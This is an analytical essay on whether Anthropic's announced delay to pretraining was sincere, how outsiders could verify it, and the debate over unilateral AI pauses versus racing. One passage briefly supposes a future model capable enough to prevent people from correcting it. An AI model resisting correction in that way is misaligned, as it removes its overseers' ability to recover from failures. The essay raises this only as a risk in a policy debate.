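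However, share prices depend on Anthropic's expected earnings, and investors can expect a sincere decision to be profitable. Better security makes a rival less likely to steal the company's most valuable asset. The White House had already forced Anthropic's flagship models offline once that year, and looking careful may help the company avoid a repeat. Postponing a large training run could also free chips to serve paying customers. Investors may instead have thought six weeks too short to matter, which would not show that they doubted Amodei's honesty.

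The delay also may not have caused the whole rise. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that the shares had dipped below $83 the week before. Monday's figures imply a previous close of $91.88, so the shares had already recovered by more than 10% before Amodei published his essay. OpenAI's essay was also in the news on Monday and may have eased fears that a rival would race ahead. Isolating the delay's effect would require at least subtracting the day's movement in other AI companies' shares.

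The rise does show that the delay cost shareholders nothing that day. *Anthropic’s Pause is the Most Expensive Alarm in Corporate History* is a piece of fiction on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors LessWrong. In the story, analysts expect the company to lose 50% to 70% of its value, or $150 billion to $250 billion, and its stock market listing is on hold indefinitely. Readers therefore have little reason to suspect the fictional Anthropic of trying to please investors. The real company gained slightly more in a day than the largest loss in the story, so any evidence of sacrifice has to come from elsewhere.

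### What would make the announcement credible?

A signal is credible when an insincere company would be unlikely to send it. That depends on how much such a company would lose by sending it, whether outsiders can check it, and what happens to a company caught lying.

| | Delay in pretraining | Staff transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to an insincere company | Low: almost nothing if no run was ready | Medium: the company loses their work on capabilities whatever its motive |
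| Ease of checking | Low without internal records | Medium: many colleagues would know |
| Penalty for lying | Medium for a false date, low for a false motive | Medium for false numbers, low if people later drift back |

The announcement is weak evidence of sincerity, even if the delay was a large sacrifice, because Amodei could have written the same paragraph whether or not a run was ready in November. If one was ready, Anthropic gave up part of its lead just as a rival was advancing. The day before the essay, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the leap in its Gemini model, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. If no run was ready, Anthropic gave up nothing by announcing a delay.

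RogerDearnaley was right to put more weight on the transfers. An engineer who spends the day on security isn't improving a model's capabilities that day, whatever the chief executive's motives. Constantin reports that the people now moving include several of Anthropic's most senior capabilities leads, who are presumably hard to replace. The latest group, of 100 or more people, is only about 2% of the workforce, though it must be a larger share of the teams that train models. Claude could also take over some of their old work, since by October it was leading about a quarter of the company's AI development tasks. Still, faking the transfers would take some effort, because Anthropic would have to count people whose jobs already overlapped with security or quietly return the transferred staff to their old jobs in the spring.

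Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission in September that, however long Anthropic's safety reports are, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same is true of his essay. The transfers are easier to check because colleagues on both the old and new teams notice them. The hold on general releases, which Constantin says caused some launches to slip, is easier still because anyone can see what Anthropic is selling. It probably also cost the company revenue immediately.

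Jacob Young has some reason for his confidence in whistleblowers. Many people on a pretraining team would know if there had never been a November date, and Mills's two dozen sources show that people at these companies do talk to reporters. But someone who would risk their career to expose a dangerous model might not risk it to reveal that an existing gap in the schedule had been relabelled as a delay. Employees who own shares also have a financial reason to keep quiet about anything that would lower the share price.

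Lying about the delay would carry some legal risk. American securities law forbids a listed company to mislead investors about important facts, and Anthropic would struggle to argue that the delay was unimportant after a 15.9% rise. The FTC can pursue deceptive claims to consumers, and was already investigating. California's SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, but its maximum fine of $1 million per violation is trivial for a company of this size. All of these rules are easier to enforce against a false date than a false motive, because showing that "primarily" was a lie would require proving what Amodei was thinking.

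Karpf made a related objection to the embedded evaluators in September. Amodei had compared them with bank regulators, and Karpf replied that bank regulators have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. METR could tell the public that a claim was false, but it couldn't punish Anthropic for making it.

That leaves reputation, on which Afterimage's argument depends. A company that needs people's trust for years would be foolish to deceive them to gain a few weeks. But Afterimage made an exception for the "endgame", when superintelligence is only a few months away and the prize might be worth the lost trust. Lifland and his colleagues thought AI research would probably become fully automated during 2027. If they are right, the exception could soon apply, and Anthropic's reputation would then be a weaker guarantee of its honesty. Many of the people best placed to judge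 the company had also stopped trusting it, so it had less trust to lose.

### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful document would be Anthropic's training schedule from, say, mid-October. If pretraining was already set for January, Anthropic would not have delayed anything. If the schedule gave a firm start date in November, Archimedes's explanation would be much weaker. Chip delivery dates and progress reports on the data would show whether the company could have met that date.

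Outsiders would next examine the company's records of how it used its computing power. A reservation for a large pretraining run, and its cancellation, should be easy to find. They could then check logs from November to January to see how Anthropic used the chips instead. If it used most of them for reinforcement learning on its next commercial models, it would have reordered its work more than slowed it down, though it could still have been sincere about protecting the weights. If it used the chips to serve customers and run alignment experiments, the sacrifice would look more like the one Amodei described.

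Minutes of the decision would show when Anthropic made it, and perhaps why. The date matters because Anthropic went public on 19 November. If executives had settled on the delay before then, people who bought shares that day might reasonably ask why they weren't told. If executives decided afterwards, they changed a major plan very shortly before the run was due to start. Test results from unreleased models, and any correspondence with the government about them, would help to confirm or rule out an undisclosed discovery.

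To check the staff transfers, an evaluator would need a list of who worked on what at the start of November and another from the middle of 2027. The second list matters more because Anthropic says the transfers are indefinite, and because the temptation to reverse them will be strongest after pretraining starts.

METR's staff inside the company could inspect the schedule and the logs and report only whether they matched Amodei's account, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish these records. For later runs, Anthropic could do something even simpler and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each dated schedule. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the schedule's contents but would no longer match if anyone altered them. Anthropic could later show the schedule to an evaluator, who could confirm that nobody had rewritten it.

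Outsiders can't fully tell from records of schedules and chips whether Anthropic delayed out of conviction or under pressure, because a company would cancel a chip reservation for either reason. They may learn more from what Anthropic does in January. If its security work is unfinished and a rival has just released a stronger model, extending the delay would be expensive, and a company that had acted mainly for publicity probably wouldn't do it. If pretraining starts on time, outsiders will learn much less, because the security work may have been finished.

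## Should Anthropic stop altogether instead of slowing down?

Many of Anthropic's critics care little whether the delay was sincere, because they think a company that fears its own product should stop building it. Amodei rejected a halt to AI development in the same essay, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that it can be built safely.

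### Amodei's reasons for continuing

Amodei has personal reasons to care about AI's benefits. In September, he wrote that he survived an early cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is right, more people will die of them with every year of delay.

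But the same accounting can justify quite long delays. About 60 million people die each year, and 1% of the world's population is about 80 million. Even if AI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. The benefits of AI are a good reason to hurry only if an extra year of safety work would lower that chance by less.

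His point about authoritarian states is a stronger argument against a pause by the whole United States than against a halt at one company. By his own figures, the leading American companies are only a few months apart. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI or Google would probably gain first, not a Chinese developer. Some critics of Anthropic do value the American lead. On 3 December, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #197* that AI would gain capabilities nobody had planned for, and that some of the consequences could be terrifying, especially if closed American models were not well ahead.

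When Amodei calls a halt "infeasible", he must mean a halt across the whole field, because any company can stop its own work. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so if one company stopped, the others would carry on. He therefore thinks how people build AI matters more than whether one company does. He thinks the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it, and he rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

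Amodei's promise to stop if he ever came to think safe AI impossible sets a very low bar for continuing. Someone could put the chance of catastrophe at 60% and still believe that AI can be built safely, or could believe that this will be possible in twenty years but that trying now would be reckless. Neither belief would oblige Anthropic to stop under the promise as worded.

### Racing to the top from second place

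Amodei's race to the top is meant to make every company's models safer, not just Anthropic's. Besides the competition for staff, he expects rivals to adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and he expects Anthropic's detailed risk reports to help the public oversee the industry. He insists that this doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. But he admits to "a real tension", because the lead that gives Anthropic its influence also speeds up the field.

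Mowshowitz replied on 2 December that Anthropic is running two races, one to superintelligence and one to better safety practices, and that it draws its rivals into both. That might be worthwhile if the best practices could make a superintelligence safe, but he thinks they fall far short. He also cited a footnote in which Amodei says that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading, though not "quite as powerfully". If so, Anthropic could drop back to second place, or a tie for first, and keep much of its influence while doing less to speed everyone up.

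Falling back to second place is a serious alternative to both leading and stopping, and Amodei's footnote makes it hard for him to dismiss. It also contradicts the remark on Calvin's list that "you can't do safety from second place". Nobody has estimated how much influence Anthropic would lose by falling back, or how much its lead speeds up its competitors, so it is hard to say whether second place would be better. But if Anthropic believed the footnote, it would at least have to explain why it needs to be first.

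Competition for staff is also limited, because it spreads only practices that a company can adopt while still competing, such as embedded evaluators and perhaps a 14-day waiting period. It can't spread a halt, because a company that copied one would no longer be competing. Mowshowitz has a smaller worry, that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic will cite its favourite practices whether or not they care about them, and so mislead rivals about what attracts people. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

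Mowshowitz's main objection is to what he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the belief that competent work and moderate caution can reduce the risks of AI to an acceptable level. He agrees that careless developers could make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models apart from the economic and social ones. But he disputes that this will stay true of superintelligence, and says Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

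The two cases differ in whether anyone can learn from a failure. An operator can investigate an incident and fix the cause, as airlines do after a crash. If a model became capable enough to prevent people from correcting it, they might not be able to recover from the first serious failure. Good operations would still help, but developers could not achieve them in the usual way, by learning from serious failures. Mowshowitz had written in October that Anthropic looks great to anyone who thinks the problem is hard but within reach of its methods. He thought the outlook was grim for everyone if the problem is much harder than that.

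### The dispute over stopping alone

The safety community had been arguing about unilateral halts for a month before the delay. Scott Alexander, a blogger many of its members read, coined the name **SURA** ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness") for a position he opposes. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if they expect their rivals to continue. Their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment, and countries should restrict AI even if other countries don't.

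Alexander's first choice is a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He doubts it will happen, and calls the alternatives Plan C. In Plan C, the more careful companies build as long a lead as they can, pause together when AI is about to become dangerous, and concentrate on making one system safe. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up. In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks Plan C accounts for a large share of the futures in which humanity survives, and that SURA ruins it by removing the careful people from the race.

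*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) makes a similar argument in economic terms. Monitoring models and delaying risky ones costs money, so a company needs a lead and some market power to afford it. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and the industry would take bigger risks. Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within three years, which makes an immediate halt less urgent and a few months' delay safer, since there would be time to recover from the delay. The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.

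Mowshowitz accepts that the importance of Plan C is Alexander's best point. He is not sure alignment under Plan C is hopeless, though he respects people who think it is. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help even Plan C, and he thinks people who quit with a public warning obviously raise awareness. The response to Coxon's resignation supports him, although losing a whole company would be a much bigger sacrifice than losing one researcher, and one resignation is little evidence of what effect that would have.

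Two days before Amodei's essay, Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to Plan C on moral grounds in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He used an idea from Alexander's earlier writing, that logical debate is an "asymmetric weapon" because it works better for people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argued that racing to build powerful AI is like violence in this respect, because any company or country can decide that it is the responsible one and has to win. If everyone who sincerely believed this acted on it, they would all race. He concluded that Plan C, despite its gentler tone, amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls to win the AI race.

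Buterin is right that sincerity can't justify racing, since rivals may be equally sincere. But companies can also differ in ways that outsiders can see. Outsiders could see, for instance, that Anthropic had held back Mythos. A rule that ignored such evidence would treat the most careful developer and the most reckless one alike. Buterin claimed only medium confidence in his argument, and said that anyone more confident than that about where AI is going was "totally crazy".

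Alexander replied with analogies, which *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) reproduced on 3 December. He thinks war is evil, but would not ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally or good people to desert its army. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one to disarm while its enemies kept theirs. He also accepted that the careful companies might fail to agree on a pause among themselves, and Plan C depends on that agreement.

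Pace thought these analogies left out the danger of the weapon itself. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government, if it stopped the cartels, should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would end all human life, whoever fired them.

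The right analogy depends on how much safer the world would be if Anthropic won. It makes sense for Ukraine to fight because victory and defeat would be very different outcomes. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it matters little who builds one, and Pace's comparisons fit better. But those comparisons also include a government that can stop both sides. Amodei has asked for a government with that power over AI companies, but none exists yet.

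Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, responded to Amodei on 2 December and supported SURA. In September, he had compared the situation to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei offering to slow down to 50. After reading the second essay, he wrote that he should have said 85 instead of 50. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world must take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever competitors do. He therefore objects to Amodei wanting the law to require a much longer waiting period than Anthropic has adopted on its own.

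Soares, posting as So8res (2026), took a less absolute position on the day of the flotation. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, he wrote that he had no confident answer on whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can build it more safely than others. But he was confident that anyone who does so must also do everything in their power "to *change the circumstances*" that make it seem necessary. By this standard Anthropic could continue, but besides working carefully and delaying voluntarily, it would have to spend its money and influence on ending the race.

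### How much of a lead would Anthropic have to spend?

Plan C works only if the careful companies have enough of a lead to pause when it matters. The day before the announcement, the pseudonymous LessWrong user CA23 (2026) argued in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic probably won't have that lead. CA23 inferred the company's strategy from its behaviour rather than its statements. On this reading, Anthropic is racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, and plans to then pause and use its lead for alignment research. After that, it would complete the intelligence explosion and gamble on a **pivotal act**, a drastic step that would stop anyone else from building dangerous AI.

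CA23 thinks the strategy is deeply flawed but begins with six points in its favour.

- Making humanity lastingly safe from AI is very hard, and this is one of the few plans for it that anyone has fully worked out.
- The strategy might be the best available if the risk of misalignment is negligible.
- People today are not especially moral, which could be a reason for Anthropic to gather power.
- Anthropic's models are less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.
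- Commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.
- Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

The last of these is the effect Amodei claims for the race to the top, and it carries some weight because it comes from a critic. The point about power would alarm many who signed the statement against Anthropic, since they accuse the company of already thinking this way. Amodei can't use the point about negligible risk, because he doesn't think the risk is negligible.

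CA23 estimates that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead when it most needs to use it. If that is right, Anthropic could not repeat even a six-week delay at that point without another company overtaking it. A month of lead would be somewhat more useful than it sounds if AI were doing most of the alignment research by then, but AI would be speeding up the rival's work too.

The delay came a day after CA23 claimed that Anthropic races "as fast as possible", and it is weak evidence against that claim. Better security would also suit the strategy that CA23 describes, because a company that plans to use its lead for a pause has good reason to protect its weights. Their theft could quickly erase the lead.

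### Pausing first and negotiating afterwards

The AI Futures Project thinks a slowdown would need to last many years. Lifland and his colleagues don't believe that researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up the work. They think no company or country has a long enough lead, and America's lead over China is far too short, so they conclude that a safe slowdown probably needs an international agreement.

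They would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious. The government would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese Communist Party seemed determined to race, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China, and look for ways to slow China down.

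With this fallback, Lifland concedes a good deal to Amodei. Neither wants China to win a race to superintelligence, and both want international coordination. But Amodei would have American companies continue more slowly while diplomats work, and Lifland would have them stop. Lifland also reads Amodei as believing that a domestic slowdown could be enough to make the risk very small, though Amodei doesn't explicitly say so.

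Pausing first is risky because every month of talks would shorten the American lead, so a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could negotiate slowly and in bad faith. The AI Futures Project would end the pause once China seemed set on racing, but that may be hard to recognise in time. On the other hand, a country racing as fast as it can will struggle to persuade anyone that it wants to slow down. Amodei would keep export controls on chips during any talks, which should make it harder for China to catch up under either plan. He also welcomed a hotline that the White House had arranged with China for reporting AI incidents.

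Anthropic could not carry out Lifland's plan by itself. A halt at one company might strengthen the signal to China, but the Chinese government would have little reason to treat it as a US decision while OpenAI and Google continued.

### What RogerDearnaley's odds imply

In a comment under StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley gave the clearest defence of Amodei's refusal to stop alone. He wrote that Amodei has repeatedly put the chance of an AI catastrophe at around 15–25%, which is high enough to cause great concern. But he argued that stopping unilaterally is a bad bet if there is an 80% chance that things go well when Anthropic builds superintelligence quickly, and only a 60% chance when someone else in the race does.

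Dearnaley describes Anthropic's aim as developing AI safely before someone else can do it unsafely, which is close to the description Amodei rejects in his essay. Dearnaley's argument can still be right, but it is a defense of racing to be first, even if Anthropic doesn't call it that.

He didn't work out the bet, and the arithmetic from here on is not his. Let *p* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it continues. The chance of a good outcome is then:

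0.8*p* + 0.6(1 − *p*) = 0.6 + 0.2*p*

If Anthropic stops, someone else is certain to be first. The chance of a good outcome is then 60% plus whatever its departure adds to the others' chances, for example by easing the race or frightening governments into acting. Stopping is better only if that addition is more than 0.2*p*. If *p* is 40%, continuing gives a 68% chance, so stopping would have to add more than 8 percentage points. The others' chance of failure would have to fall by more than a fifth, from 40% to below 32%.

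That threshold is high, but it depends heavily on the gap between 80% and 60%. Afterimage, replying to Dearnaley, expected Amodei to think the risk very low, "possibly under 1%", if his company got there first with him in charge. If Amodei also puts the overall risk at 20%, and *p* is 40%, he must think the others have about a 67% chance of success. Other estimates of the odds make the threshold much lower.

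| View of the odds | Good outcome if Anthropic is first | Good outcome if another company is first | Gain needed to justify stopping, at *p* = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dearnaley's illustration | 80% | 60% | 8 points |
| Amodei's view, if Afterimage is right | 99% | 67% | 13 points |
| Anthropic is only slightly safer than its rivals | 80% | 75% | 2 points |
| Nobody is likely to succeed | 10% | 5% | 2 points |

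Someone who thinks that nobody is likely to succeed can easily favour stopping, even if they agree that Anthropic is twice as likely to succeed as anyone else. Amodei's confidence in his own company inclines him against stopping. Neither side can prove its estimates, and a chief executive is badly placed to judge how much safer his leadership makes the world.

Anthropic's effect on its rivals matters as much as the eight-point gap. If its lead makes them hurry and lowers their safety by five points, its departure would restore those points, and the other benefits of stopping would need to total only three. If its good example instead raises their safety by five points, and they would drop the practices they copied once it left, the other benefits would need to total 13. Amodei describes both effects in his essay but doesn't say which is larger.

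The calculation also assumes that whoever builds superintelligence first settles the outcome for everyone, which looks doubtful with a lead of under a month. Suppose Anthropic builds one with an 80% chance of being safe, and a rival follows weeks later with one that has a 60% chance. If both have to be safe, and the two chances are independent, the chance of a good outcome is only 48%. Coming first helps much less unless the winner can prevent or contain the second system, which may be why CA23 thinks Anthropic's strategy ends in a pivotal act.

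### How a temporary or shared pause changes the odds

Dearnaley compared continuing with stopping for good. In his 3 November post, Irving had accused Alexander of attacking a strawman by assuming much the same choice. In the scenario Irving described, the company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too, and move the staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. It would resume training if nobody followed.

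A temporary pause sets Anthropic back far less than a permanent halt would. Suppose the pause reduced Anthropic's chance of being first from 40% to 35%. On Dearnaley's odds, the chance of a good outcome would fall from 68% to 67% if nobody followed. Suppose also that this chance would rise to 90% if everyone joined. The pause would then be worth trying if it had more than about a 4% chance of persuading the others, while a permanent halt would need about a 27% chance. The 35% and 90% figures are only illustrative, but a temporary pause is much easier to justify than a permanent halt as long as Anthropic loses little of its position.

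Irving argues that it would not be any easier to have every company promise to pause if the others do, because such a promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its competitors are doing and how they would respond, which companies don't usually do. A company that simply pauses gives the others something definite to respond to.

Anthropic's delay partly resembles the milder version of Irving's proposal, in which small-scale research continues. But Anthropic delayed only one stage of training for one model, and its terms for resuming don't depend on whether OpenAI or Google does the same.

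If all the leading companies slowed down equally, Anthropic would keep its chance of being first. On Dearnaley's odds, the total would still be 0.6 + 0.2*p*, plus whatever the extra time added to everyone's safety, so even a one-point improvement would be worth having. His premises therefore support a joint slowdown as firmly as they oppose a lone halt, and he thought it was rational for Anthropic to say publicly that everyone should slow down but that it won't stop alone.

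Companies outside the agreement would complicate this. Suppose a slowdown among American companies raised the chance of a Chinese developer being first from 5% to 15%, and that such a developer had a 40% chance of a good outcome. The American companies' own chance of a good outcome would then have to rise by a little over three points to keep the overall chance the same. A longer slowdown would give them more time to improve safety, but also give the outsider more time to catch up. An agreement that included China would remove much of that risk, if each side could check that the other was keeping to it.

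## Did the delay repair relations with the safety community?

In the first few days, the delay repaired very little. Critics who had been arguing with Anthropic about policy gave Amodei some credit but kept most of their objections, and people who want a ban on superintelligence said he hadn't gone far enough. Most of the credit was for other parts of his essay, not the six-week delay.

### Welcome, qualified welcome and rejection

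The warmest responses came from LessWrong users on 30 November and 1 December. Jacob Young thought the statement "worth celebrating" because it is good for the head of the top AI company to state his concerns openly. RogerDearnaley defended Amodei, writing "This isn't just a delay" and citing the staff transfers and the work on security. Both were commenting on a post by StanislavKrym that soon had 82 points. The score shows that readers thought the news worth seeing, but it doesn't measure their opinion of Anthropic.

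On 1 December, Lifland commended Amodei for publishing his thoughts, but subtitled his reply "A step in the right direction, but not far enough". He had "serious disagreements" with Amodei's essay, mainly over whether to pause and how much depends on a deal with China. He liked the 14-day waiting period best of the voluntary measures.

When Mowshowitz responded on 2 December, he was warmer about Amodei's legal proposals than about Anthropic. He found it frustrating that Amodei feels obliged to open his essays with AI's great potential. He referred readers to what he had written in October about Anthropic's record, so the delay doesn't seem to have changed his view of the company. Häggström, who responded the same day, thought less of Amodei's plan than he had in September.

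Other critics said on 1 December that the proposals would still allow dangerous progress, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar renewed their call for a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI until federal safeguards exist. "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control," Casar said. Sanders and Casar are not members of the safety community, but their bill is close to what many of Anthropic's harshest critics want.

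Semblen summarises two experts' objections from the same article. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit that teaches people what AI can do, called the proposed waiting periods "too fast". Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said Anthropic's lobbying had undermined AI regulation. Amodei could partly satisfy Yoon by proposing a longer wait, but a better proposal wouldn't answer Bullock, who was objecting to what Anthropic had already done in private with lawmakers.

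News coverage in the first days included no response to the delay from Hendrycks or his Center for AI Safety, Coxon, PauseAI, or Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. They may have responded elsewhere, and a few days' silence doesn't show whether they approved.

### Have any critics changed what they do?

Most of the people who responded at length had not put their names prominently to the break with Anthropic. The site of *The MisAnthropic Statement* lists the leaders of several campaign groups, including Andrea Miotti and Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which campaigns against building superintelligence. It doesn't list Lifland, Mowshowitz, Häggström, Yoon or Bullock, though any of them could be among the hundreds of signatories it doesn't display. Their responses are therefore a poor guide to whether the signatories have softened toward Anthropic.

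The essay gives the signers some reason to soften their criticism, but not much. Their first charge was that Anthropic warns of recursive self-improvement while racing to build it. A 14-day wait slows the race slightly, but Anthropic is still in it. Their second charge was that the company had weakened its safety pledges. The delay resembles what the old pledge required, but Amodei didn't restore that pledge and wrote only that Anthropic hopes to "formalize" its voluntary steps over time.

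The essay responds best to the third charge, that Anthropic's lobbying is self-serving. If Anthropic now lobbies for the law that Amodei described, that charge will soon be out of date. But the statement also accuses Anthropic of trying to amass power, and a delay does nothing about that because the same people still run the company.

A withdrawn signature would be hard to spot, because the site gives no dates for the names it displays. News reports would be more likely to mention a cancelled protest or a critic agreeing to work with Anthropic. Semblen's list of events, which draws on 27 articles and posts and runs to 1 December, includes neither, nor any resignation over the delay. But the list covers only two days, and people seldom reverse a public stand that quickly. METR's staff cooperate closely with Anthropic, but they began in October, so the delay can't be the reason.

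### Where the essay narrowed the policy gap

Lifland supports Amodei's first three principles for legislation (risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators) without reservation. The two disagree about the fourth, a waiting period, mainly over its length. According to Nolan, Amodei proposed the wait to address some of the safety community's concerns about recursive self-improvement, which had long been a source of tension. Lifland's group was already working on the same idea, which it called "deployment lags". Whether or not Amodei got the idea from them, he and some of his critics now want the same kind of rule, and they should find it easier to compromise on the number of days than on whether to halt.

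Mowshowitz wrote that he strongly agreed with Amodei on two other points, state law and liability. On state law, Amodei recalled publicly fighting a 2025 attempt to stop states from regulating AI without putting any federal law in place. Mowshowitz called that attempt "absurd". He thinks a federal law should override state laws as narrowly as possible, and only on the specific matters it already covers. He would give Congress more room to override the states on ordinary questions such as content labelling, deepfakes and child safety, but not on frontier AI.

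Anthropic's October draft proposed nearly the opposite. It left the states a role in child protection but displaced much of their law on frontier safety. Amodei's essay therefore moved the company closer to Mowshowitz's position on the part Mowshowitz cared about most. Amodei left himself some room, though, by saying that federal law would "primarily" be a floor.

The second point was about liability. Under American tort law, people can sue a company whose carelessness has harmed them, and Amodei would keep that right even if the company had obeyed the new AI law. For example, if a developer passed every federal test but ignored an engineer's warning about a dangerous flaw, someone hurt by that flaw could still sue.

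Amodei and Mowshowitz both disagree that liability alone would keep AI safe. Mowshowitz calls it a vital tool but says that companies' incentives "do not line up". One reason is that a catastrophe could cost far more than any company owns, so fear of lawsuits cannot make a company careful enough. Victims would also struggle to prove carelessness while the developer holds all the records. The risk assessments and outside evaluators' reports that Amodei also proposes might help, because they would leave evidence that a court could demand.

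Amodei and Mowshowitz also largely agree about the argument that the United States can't slow down because of China. Mowshowitz accepts that America has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China. Amodei backs three bills to tighten controls on chip exports, and Mowshowitz supports them from what he knows, though he hasn't read them in full.

However, Anthropic has now set out its position in an essay and a draft bill that don't obviously match. David Sacks, an investor well outside the safety community who became the White House's AI adviser in 2025, also noticed this. According to Semblen, he said the draft sets a lower threshold for frontier models than Amodei's essay implies. A lower threshold would bring more models under the law. Sacks and the safety researchers probably want opposite corrections, but both have reason to ask which document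 Anthropic will take to Congress.

### Why agreement on laws did not bring trust

People can agree with a company about regulation without trusting it, and often they want regulation because they distrust the company. Lifland and Amodei, for instance, both want government to be able to block dangerous models, but Lifland wants this because he doesn't trust companies to judge their own risks, a concern that applies to Anthropic as much as to any other company.

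Well before the delay, critics had agreed with some of Amodei's ideas while opposing his power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on 17 September, Karpf (2026) agreed with him that competition for money can make AI more dangerous, and was willing to grant that his concern was genuine. But Amodei's company was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares, and Karpf objected to letting the industry police itself. He wanted people to take Amodei's writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power".

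The delay is open to the same objection, because Anthropic chose its length and will judge when it can end. A law would take some of those choices away from the company. Someone who shares Karpf's view could therefore support most of Amodei's legislative outline without being reassured by the delay, or could even see the delay as another example of the problem.

Agreement on principles also leaves open the details, which lobbyists often work on. For example, Amodei's waiting period would apply to a model with "significantly greater capabilities", and it would be much stricter if an agency decided what counts as significant than if companies did. Critics like Bullock, who judge Anthropic by its lobbying, would have to see which version the company asked for.

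Safety measures can make some critics more worried. A well-publicised delay improves the reputation for safety that the MisAnthropic Statement accuses Anthropic of exploiting. The race to the top depends on careful practices earning such rewards. But critics who think the reputation is undeserved will see a popular half-measure as extra help for a company that shouldn't be building superintelligence at all. Lifland can count the same delay as a small gain without disagreeing with them about the facts.

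### Did rival companies follow?

The race to the top depends on rivals following, and OpenAI published something similar on the same day. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to go on building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want AI companies to agree on those limits and put safeguards in place before each step up. Altman added on X that the limits could rise over time, as confidence in safety measures increases and "as human capabilities grow", quoted by Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

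This is close to Amodei's fifth principle, since both would allow more capable models only when safety had improved to match. Westover's objection to safety cases therefore applies to both. A limit on superintelligence also does little to slow a company before it reaches that point, and Lifland's group worries about an earlier stage, when AI takes over AI research.

The limit would also be hard to define, because "smarter than people" could mean smarter at one important thing or at nearly everything. AI has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, yet people are still better at plenty of ordinary work. Casar and Altman both talk about keeping AI under human control, but Altman's limits would change over time, unlike Casar's permanent ban.

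OpenAI's essay is weak evidence that the company was following Anthropic's lead. Landymore notes that it appeared "mere hours" after Amodei's, on the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release. A large company is unlikely to write and approve a policy like that in an afternoon, so OpenAI had probably prepared it already. OpenAI had also delayed its own training more than two months before Anthropic did, so if either company copied the other's delay, it was Anthropic. Anthropic could still claim to have added a delay that no incident had forced.

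RogerDearnaley's comment suggests a common cause. He thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had made distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) much harder for Chinese companies, which were falling behind as a result, while AI was speeding up research at the American ones. If so, both American companies had become less afraid of losing to China and could slow down at about the same time without needing each other's example. Lotz notes that both have acknowledged that slowing down for safety puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

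The companies may also have been competing to seem more responsible. Days earlier, as Lotz recounts, Mills had reported a growing consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity would safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the reporting and rejected the idea that people should surrender their free will to AI. OpenAI then published an essay and, in its title, sided firmly with human control. Amodei says he wants roughly this kind of competition, but it will make AI safer only if it changes what companies do, and publishing a statement is much easier than delaying pretraining.

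Embedded evaluators are a better example for Amodei. Anthropic committed to them first, in September, and he points out that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps for the whole industry. But a rival that admits evaluators may be responding to the government rather than to Anthropic's success in recruiting staff. Karpf reported that Altman and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but that doesn't commit them to its proposals.

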